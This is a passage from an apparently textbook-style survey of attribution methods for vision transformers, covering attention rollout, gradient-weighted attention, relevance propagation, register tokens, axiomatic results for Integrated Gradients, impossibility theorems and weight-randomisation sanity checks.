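In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with the effects of replacing words was 0.71 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The advantage was much smaller in a larger pretrained text model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions. They tested only text models, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues soon used rollout to draw the attention maps of their vision transformer.

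Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow that can pass from a patch to the class token. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer of the verb model. But its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

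### Networks without a suitable attention matrix

Rollout needs a square attention matrix in every layer, the same set of tokens throughout, and a class token whose row can be read at the end, but some vision transformers have none of these.

The Swin transformer computes attention only within small windows of the image, so each layer has many small attention matrices. We could place them in one large matrix with zeros elsewhere, but Swin also merges neighbouring patches between some layers. The matrices before and after a merge have different sizes, and rollout has no rule for connecting them. The Pyramid Vision Transformer reduces the number of keys and values to save computation, so its attention matrices can have more rows than columns, and we cannot add an identity matrix to them. Neither model has a class token. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis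 and colleagues, 2026) draws maps for both by averaging the attention that each token receives from all the others, which differs from the class token's attention.

Linear attention avoids comparing every query with every key. It transforms the queries and keys separately and combines the keys with the values before using the queries, so it never forms an attention matrix. We could compute the equivalent weights afterwards, but for some transformations they can be negative or fail to sum to 1, and rollout could not then treat them as proportions of information.

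### What attention weights leave out

Even with a complete set of matrices, attention weights describe only part of the computation:

- **Values.** Attention passes on the weight times the value vector. If patch 1 has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1, it adds a vector of length 0.2. If patch 2 has a weight of 0.6 but a value vector of length 0.1, it adds only 0.06, although its weight is three times as large.
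- **Feed-forward layers.** These can amplify or suppress what a patch contributed, but rollout treats them as if they did nothing.
- **The classifier head.** This determines whether a given piece of information raises "boat" or "lorry". Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, conclude that rollout can only describe the features the network extracts, not how the head uses them.

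Averaging over heads loses information too, because the model may rely on some heads far more than others. Attention weights are never negative, so a patch that counted against a label looks the same as one that supported it. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for this, because it adds up contributions that should cancel out. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, warns that a token can receive high attention without being important for the class.

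### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing argued about whether attention weights explain predictions before vision transformers existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models in which a recurrent network reads the words in both directions and a single attention layer combines the results. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

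Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently correlate with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the model's output. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01.

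Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, detached from the part of the network that normally computes them. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs only one number, so other weights that give the same result are easy to find. Finding them does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

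Their own tests gave mixed results. On two news datasets, models with equal weights on all words did almost as well as models with learned attention, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains anything. In another test, they gave a trained model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On hospital records for diabetes, this network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend to different words, and 0.404 with equal weights. On records for anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the originals.

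The diabetes result shows that the attention weights highlighted words useful for the task, but it does not show that the original model relied on them. Similarly, a map of the hull could help a second classifier recognise boats even if the first had relied on the water. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also questions how Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their alternative models. These had to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which severely limited how different their attention could become.

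Neither side tested images or a transformer with many layers of attention, but one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is still relevant. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that kept each word separate, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This suggests much of the problem comes from mixing information between tokens before attention combines them. Raw attention from the last layer of a vision transformer should therefore have the same weakness. The result is less relevant to rollout, which tries to account for the mixing. But a transformer, too, can sometimes give the same output with different attention weights.

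### Bright spots in the background

Another problem is that attention maps from large vision transformers often contain a few very bright patches in plain areas of background, as Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, the tokens at these positions had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens made up about 2% of the total. In the largest model, they began to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

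To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. These models recovered the position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, but that of a bright-spot token only 22.8%. Yet the bright-spot tokens were much better for classifying the whole image on some datasets. On a dataset of aircraft types, they gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for ordinary tokens, though on ImageNet the gap was only about three percentage points.

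Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on the attention map shows where the class token gets its information, but the pixels at that position may not matter.

The proposed fix is to add a few register tokens to the sequence. These tokens start with learned values that do not depend on the image, take part in attention like any other token, and are not used directly in the output. Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of model with registers, and the unusually long vectors disappeared from the patch tokens in all three. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's maps. ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

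Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but found that other claims do not hold for every model. Some smaller models also have tokens with unusually long vectors. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, a patch can receive very high attention without having a long vector, so searching for long vectors will miss some bright spots.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, controlled where the spots appear. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, they found that fewer than ten units in one feed-forward layer had consistently high activations at the affected positions. By editing a small set of such units, they could move the spots to patches of their choice, and the class token's attention shifted to those patches. They could also move the spots to an extra token outside the image without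 retraining the model. This removed the spots from the map, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%.

This is strong evidence that the position of a bright spot is a poor guide to what the model detects there. But the stored information matters, since accuracy fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues switched the units off instead of moving their activity. A clean map also leaves out the attention that goes to the registers. The information in the registers came from image patches, and raw attention cannot show which ones.

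### Weighting attention by the class gradient

Gradient-weighted attention makes the map depend on the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply every attention weight by the derivative of the class logit with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

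Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∂S_c/∂A × A), where × multiplies the matrices entry by entry.

The method then combines the layers much as rollout does. It starts with R = I and replaces R with R + Ā R at each layer, from first to last. The class token's row of the final R gives the map.

The gradient brings back much of what raw attention leaves out. Within one head, token i receives o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The derivative of the logit with respect to the weight A_ij is therefore

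∂S_c/∂A_ij = v_j · ∂S_c/∂o_i.

The first factor is the value vector that the attention weight multiplies. The second is how the result affects the class logit through all later layers, including the feed-forward layers and the classifier head.

In the example with two patches, the last-layer weights were 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the derivatives of the "boat" logit with respect to these weights are 2 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0.4 and −0.6, so after clipping the scores are 0.4 and 0, and only patch 1 appears on the map. If the derivatives for "lorry" are −1 and 2, the scores are 0 and 1.2, and only patch 2 appears. Raw attention gives patch 2 the higher score for both classes.

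Text models provide some evidence for this approach. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports earlier results in which attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the importance of words better than attention alone. However, the derivative treats each weight as free to change by itself, even though raising one weight must lower others in the same row. The method also suffers from saturation, as the plain gradient does.

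Clipping also hides evidence against a class, such as patch 2 counting against "boat" in the example. When Cui and colleagues kept the negative products, their maps of pictures with two kinds of animal showed one animal as evidence for the chosen class and the other as evidence against it. In pictures with a single object, the maps covered the object poorly unless they introduced a second class for contrast. When they used absolute values instead, the maps no longer distinguished between classes. These findings come from looking at example pictures, so they are weak evidence about faithfulness.

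LeGrad also uses gradients with respect to the attention maps. According to *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026), it computes these gradients in each layer and combines them across layers to find influential regions of the image.

### Passing the class score backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the heat maps of the horse classifier, is another way to include the whole network. It passes the class score backward, dividing each unit's score among that unit's inputs according to how much they contributed. Ideally the total stays the same from layer to layer. Transformers make this difficult in two places.

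A skip connection adds two numbers. If they are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and dividing a score of 1 between them in proportion gives them scores of 1,000 and −999. The total is correct, but the individual scores are enormous. Multiplying attention weights by values causes a different problem, because both factors depend on the image. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Crediting each factor with its size times its derivative gives each a score of 2, so the total doubles to 4.

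In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues rescaled the scores at both places to restore the total and keep each side's share within bounds. They then multiplied each attention weight's score by its gradient, set negative products to zero and combined the layers as in rollout. In their example images with two objects, the method produced a different map for each object, which rollout and raw attention could not do.

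AttnLRP instead uses a fixed rule for each type of operation. For the product of weights and values, it gives each factor half of the credit, so in the example above each gets 1 and the total stays at 2. It replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around the current input. It passes scores through layer normalisation unchanged, because a gradient multiplied by its input nearly vanishes there. The scores continue back to the input, so AttnLRP can produce a map of pixels as well as patches. The rules are still a choice, since nothing in the network implies that a weight and a value deserve equal credit.

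### Steering rollout toward a class

Jo and colleagues change rollout's matrices to favour patches that matter for the predicted class. They first compute a score for every patch with Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a layer's features by the gradient of a class score. They rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1 and give the class token a score of 1. In every layer's matrix, they multiply the entry for tokens i and j by both tokens' scores, d_i and d_j, then rescale each row to sum to 1. They then combine the matrices as in ordinary rollout.

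In the product d_i d_j, only d_j has an effect unless d_i is zero, because d_i is the same throughout row i and cancels when the row is rescaled. This differs from Jo and colleagues' explanation that the product favours connections between tokens that both matter. The formula also makes each patch's Grad-CAM score a factor in its final score. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score always gets zero, no matter how much attention it receives. So the class information in these maps comes entirely from Grad-CAM, and any Grad-CAM mistakes will carry over.

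To measure how much a map depends on the class, Jo and colleagues compared maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. Their measure is zero if both maps rank the patches in the same order. On 800 ImageNet images and a base-sized vision transformer, rollout scored 0.000, Chefer and colleagues' relevance method 0.027 and the new method 0.259. A variant of rollout that uses gradients only to weight the heads also scored 0.000.

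A higher score is not always better, because the runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, and a faithful method might highlight much the same patches for both. On the smallest model tested, the new method depended on the class more than the other methods did, but it scored worst when Jo and colleagues removed or restored parts of the image.

### Combining attention with paths and noise

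Two other methods apply the ideas behind Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to attention. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, follows a path inside the network as well as a path from a reference image to the photograph. For a vision transformer, the simpler version works like this:

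1. Form 10 images along the path that Integrated Gradients follows.
2. For each image, run the network up to the last layer's attention matrices and form 10 versions of these matrices, scaled from near zero to full size.
3. For each of the 100 combinations, finish running the network and compute a version of rollout in which each attention matrix has been multiplied by its gradient.
4. Average the results and weight them by the difference between the attention and its zero reference.

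A second version also scales the attention in the second-to-last layer, which raises the number of combinations to 1,000. Integrated Gradients is the special case that follows only the path through images and uses plain gradients.

Following a path should help with saturation, as it does in Integrated Gradients. But the argument for completeness no longer applies, because it requires plain gradients and the method replaces them with a form of rollout. The map also depends partly on how the network behaves in states that no photograph could produce. In normal use, each row of attention always sums to 1, but when the matrices are scaled to 30% of full size, each row sums to 0.3.

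Smooth Noise Norm Attention is based on SmoothGrad and averages attention gradients over noisy copies of the image. Averaging should make the map less sensitive to tiny pixel changes, but it will probably do little about saturation, as with SmoothGrad.

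## What theory proves about the three kinds of map

Looking at maps cannot show which method is best. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that showed it either, because a poor result could come from the model, the attribution method, or the unnatural images that the experiment created. Instead, they chose axioms, properties that they thought every good attribution method should have, and used them to design Integrated Gradients. Other researchers have since proved limits on what methods with these properties can do.

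### The axioms

An "input" below means one colour value at one pixel or, for attention rollout, one patch.

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in only one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x must get some credit at x = 2.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero. If a classifier ignores the top row of pixels, the top row of the map is blank. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a second part of sensitivity.
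- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible image get the same map. For example, x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) are the same function, so x must get the same score in both.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the change in output, as explained earlier. If the "boat" logit is 5 for the photograph and 1 for a black image, they add up to 4.
- Linearity: if we average the logits of two classifiers, the map of the combined classifier is the average of the two maps. The same holds for any other weighted sum.
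- Symmetry: two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline. In sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), if both inputs go from 0 to 1, they share the credit equally.

The SmoothGrad column in the table refers to the exact average over unlimited noisy copies, and the rollout column follows from that method's definition.

| Axiom | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Attention rollout |
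|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Yes | No: positive and negative slopes can cancel | Only trivially: every patch gets a positive score |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | No: patches that have no effect still get a positive score |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | No: networks with the same outputs can have different attention |
| Completeness | Yes | No: the scores are slopes, not amounts | No: the scores sum to 1, including the class token's, whatever the logit |
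| Linearity | Yes | Yes, if the gradients keep their signs | No: doubling every logit leaves the map unchanged |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | No: a patch's position can change its attention without changing the output |

SmoothGrad fails sensitivity for f(x) = |x − 1|, which falls from 1 at the baseline x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. Around x = 1, the function's slope is −1 at half of the noisy copies and 1 at the other half, so SmoothGrad gives x an average of zero even though x caused the whole change. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of −1.

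Rollout fails because it ignores the value vectors. In a vision transformer whose value vectors are all zero, attention adds nothing to any token, so no patch affects the logits. Rollout still gives every patch a positive score, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Changing the keys would change the map but not the outputs. No useful network is this extreme, but rollout also counts the attention of any head whose values have little effect.

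As a technical exception, Integrated Gradients is undefined for some functions and inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1). The function has a corner wherever its two inputs are equal, as they are all along the path, so the derivatives do not exist there. A program would still return scores, but they would depend on how the network computes the maximum. If the program takes the slope of ReLU at its corner to be 0, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁.

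Layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance more generally. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that it replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold. AttnLRP has a separate rule for each type of operation, so it probably has the same problem. This is a fault if the map is meant to show which pixels affect the output, since two networks that always give the same output should then get the same map. It may not be a fault if the map is meant to show how information moves through a network, which can differ between the two and is closer to what attention maps describe.

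### Is Integrated Gradients the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms. They claimed that the only methods satisfying dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness are path methods, which work like Integrated Gradients but may take any route from the baseline to the image. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. The claim about path methods came from economics, where researchers had studied how to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands.

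Both claims turned out to be too strong. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that averages of several path methods satisfy the same axioms. One such average, the Shapley value, changes the inputs one at a time from baseline to image and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole straight path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

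Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount two sets of counterexamples. In 2022, they and Huang showed that the result from economics does not carry over directly to neural networks. In 2021, Lerma and Lucas showed that symmetry does not force the path to be straight, because it applies only when two inputs have equal values. For example, with two inputs and a baseline of (0, 0), a method could follow the straight line when x₁ = x₂ and otherwise change x₁ first and then x₂. This method satisfies symmetry, but for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) it gives all the credit to x₂, while Integrated Gradients gives it all to x₁.

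Part of the repair is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values towards the image, no input may get a negative score. With this axiom, dummy, linearity and completeness leave only averages of path methods whose inputs never move back towards the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then give four sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies:

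1. It is a single path method whose inputs never move back, and it satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. This last axiom requires the scores to stay the same if we change an input's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Symmetry makes the path straight when all inputs go from 0 to 1, and changing the units stretches that straight path to fit every other case.
2. It satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Each input's score must then be proportional to its value, like a payout to investors.
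3. It satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. Roughly, if one input's slope is never greater than another's, its score per unit of change must not be greater either. For ReLU networks, the proof also needs non-decreasing positivity or an adapted version of monotonicity.
4. It divides products according to their powers, and its scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for polynomial approximations. For x₁²x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, x₁ gets 2/3 of the credit and x₂ gets 1/3. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. This uniqueness proof covers only smooth functions, not ReLU networks.

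The proofs support using Integrated Gradients only if the user wants these extra properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. All four results also take the baseline as given, so they do not help the user choose between black, white and blurred images.

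### What complete and linear maps cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness and linearity can make a method unreliable for some common questions. Three models with a single input x show why. The baseline is x = 0 and the image is x = 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Model C falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9, then rises with a slope of 1.

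| Model | Output at baseline | Output at image | Integrated Gradients | Slope at image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B get the same score, but a slight increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A and C behave identically near the image, yet C's score is zero. With one input, completeness alone determines the score, so the score depends on the output at the baseline, which is far from the image.

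The theorem generalises this to many inputs. Suppose a user must choose between two descriptions of how the output responds to small changes in an input, such as "rises" and "falls", using only the attribution scores. For each description, consider the model that fits it but on which the user is least likely to be right. For any complete and linear method, the user's chances of being right on these two models add up to at most 1. A user who ignores the scores can also reach 1, by flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

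The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question and the class of models to include functions with bends like those of B and C. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linearity needs to hold only for models that add up a separate function of each input, which is a weaker condition than the one in the list of axioms.

The theorem applies to methods including Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines) and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. It also applies to Guided IG, because every path gives an input the same score in a model that adds up separate functions. It does not apply to the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, which are not complete, or to rollout, which is neither complete nor linear, but this does not make those methods reliable. The plain gradient does answer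 such questions correctly for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical questions: whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output, and whether the output responds at all to an input that should be irrelevant, such as a pixel in a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem does not cover what happens if a pixel takes its baseline value, because the baseline then lies within the range of changes. Integrated Gradients can still mislead on that question. In the boat example, the hull and the sail each got a share of 0.5, although removing either one changed nothing.

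The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it rules out a guarantee but does not measure how often maps mislead. We can calculate that frequency for one simple family of models. Let f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the image be x = 1. The slope there is 2a − 1. Averaging Integrated Gradients over baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 gives a score of 0.36a − 1. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for about 31% of the models. With a single baseline of 0, the signs differ for 15% of them. Bilodeau and colleagues state a minimum of 25% for a broader family, but their proof requires baselines that average to zero.

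They also tested trained networks, ten for each dataset, by changing one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better. On three datasets of small images, every method performed close to chance, so completeness and linearity cannot be the only obstacle there. These image results are weak evidence about practical use, because a single pixel rarely has much effect on a classifier and users more often ask about regions.

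Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To check whether a watermark matters, we can change its pixels and run the network again. If we know a limit on how fast the output can change, any response of a given size must extend over a minimum range of pixel values, so enough random trials will find it. In their example, the watermark has ten pixels, each changes by 5%, and the output changes no faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs detect a response of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together.

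Direct queries work only when someone already has a question. A map without a guarantee can still help people find one, as happened when heat maps of the horse classifier highlighted the source tag.

### SmoothGrad's stability

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved the link between SmoothGrad and local linear fits described earlier. The proof relies on Stein's lemma, a property of normal noise, which gives

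SG_i(x) = Cov(S_c(x + ε), ε_i) / σ².

The right-hand side is the covariance between the logit and the noise at pixel i, divided by the variance of that noise. This is the slope of a least-squares line when the noise is independent across pixels.

The best linear fit can still be poor. For example, |x − 1| is V-shaped around x = 1, but the best-fitting straight line there is flat, which also explains why SmoothGrad gives zero. The map alone does not show how well the line fits, but a user could measure how much of the variation in the logit it explains.

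Agarwal and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad is stable. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, a small change to the image changes the exact map by at most an amount proportional to G/σ times the size of the change. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels. For f(x) = |x|, the plain gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 changes by only about 0.16 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01.

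In practice, the number of copies is limited, and halving the sampling error takes about four times as many. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, 100 to 200 copies were enough, but those experiments used small networks and tabular data with at most 15 inputs. For an image classifier, G may be so large that the bound is of little use. Raising σ tightens the bound, but the map then describes a more blurred classifier.

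Stability can also conflict with other aims. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues (2022) that methods whose scores change continuously can fail near a decision boundary, where the right direction to change an input suddenly reverses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, as it defines those terms.

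### Attention weights are not unique

An attention head can produce the same output with different attention weights. Suppose a head attends to three patches whose values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 2. The middle patch is the brightest on one map and the darkest on the other, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

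*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that different attention weights can give the same head output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the head's dimension by more than one. In ViT-B/16, each row of attention has 197 weights, and each head's value vectors have 64 entries. Any change to the row that leaves the output the same must satisfy 64 equations, one for each entry, and one more equation keeps the sum of the weights at 1. This leaves at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

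The number of free directions grows with image size. At 384 by 384 pixels, the same model has 577 tokens and at least 512 free directions in each row. Gradient-weighted attention has the same problem. If the logit in the example rises by 1 for each unit of the head's output, multiplying each weight by its derivative gives (0.2, 1.2, 0.6) for the original weights and (0.4, 0.4, 1.2) for the alternative. Both sets sum to 2, but the highest-scoring patch changes from the middle one to the last.

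Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call what remains effective attention. In BERT, a text model with 64 dimensions per head, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as texts grew beyond 64 tokens. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the token that separates sentences, but effective attention did not, so the peak had made no difference to the head's output. Effective attention can be negative, so it does not suit rollout. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

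*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues ignore how a network generates its attention weights. A head's 197 weights cannot vary freely, because they are computed from a query and a set of keys. If the keys and values in ViT-B/16 stay fixed, only the 64 entries of the query can change, and they must satisfy 64 equations. By this rough count, there would normally be no continuous range of alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection against Jain and Wallace.

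The objection limits what the proof establishes about alternative networks, but a weaker conclusion still holds. The network has only one set of attention weights for a given photograph, but part of the pattern in those weights may have no effect on the output. Raw attention and rollout maps include that part.

### Why axioms do not make a map useful

Several of the axioms were first used to divide costs. People who pay for a shared project want the bills to add up to the total cost and want equal treatment for equal demands, so completeness and symmetry are reasonable requirements of fairness. But fairness does not matter for pixels. Someone checking the boat classifier wants to know whether it relies on the water, and completeness does not ensure that the map makes this visible, because the water's share could be spread too thinly over thousands of pixels to notice.

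A map that fails the axioms can still be useful. Rollout fails most of them, but in a particular trained network the patches with high attention may also be the ones that determine the label. The definition of rollout gives no reason to expect this, so only experiments on that network can show whether it is true.

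## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows what the correct attribution map looks like for an ordinary photograph and network. Researchers can, however, change the model or its training data so that they know in advance how a correct map must behave. For example, the map should change if they replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If they train a network to label a wallet "orangutan" whenever a green star appears in the picture, the map for "orangutan" should highlight the star.

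### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They were worried by the example of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a photograph without using any network. Its output looks much like some attribution maps, so a convincing map may have little to do with the model. Their test takes these steps:

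1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards one block at a time until the whole network is random. The Inception v3 network takes 17 steps.
4. Compare each new map with the original. The measures include the rank correlation between the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones.

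In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient changed in both tests, as it should. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized.

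The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they used absolute values, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of the network. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In the label test on handwritten digits, many signs similarly changed but the digit remained clearly visible, so an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

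### Why the outline survives

Random weights change only one of the two factors in an Integrated Gradients score, the average gradient. With a black baseline, the other factor is the pixel's brightness, so a white digit on a black background stays visible in the attribution map whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*. They traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis, dropping the signs of the attributions and including the black pixels.

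The black pixels have a large effect. They make up nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, and every one of them gets a score of zero in any network. Rank correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

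This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Two maps can therefore correlate almost perfectly even if they share only the black background.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random, and stayed there. They also multiplied each image by a pair of random vectors, and the two products had an average correlation of 0.42, so the shared brightness is enough to explain the remaining correlation. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

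The sum of the scores also approached zero as the weights became random. By completeness, this sum equals the change in the logit from the baseline to the image, and a random network is unlikely to give the original label a high logit. Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the weights, although a picture of absolute scores can hide this dependence.

### What passing the test means

Later critics accepted that a useful map must depend on the model, but argued that the test measures this dependence poorly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond mostly to that digit, and a random one may too, so their maps can look alike even if the method works properly.

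Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which maps of a trained network ought to differ from maps of a random one. In one task, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups of classes. Maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, while maps of a random network highlighted both pictures. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, showed this difference. The evidence consists mostly of example images, but a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation does not always ignore what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld did not test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

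Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem, which is that noise does well on the test. For two maps A and B, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an almost perfect score.

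This makes it unsafe to rank methods by how much their maps change. The plain gradient is noisy, which lowers its similarity scores whether or not it is faithful. SmoothGrad removes some of that noise, which alone could make it appear less sensitive to the weights than the plain gradient.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when a model's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, even randomised upper layers cannot respond to it, so the grass should stay dark on the map. Skip connections preserve even more of the model's original behaviour. When the researchers randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with skip connections, its logits often remained clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should change little when the model has barely changed.

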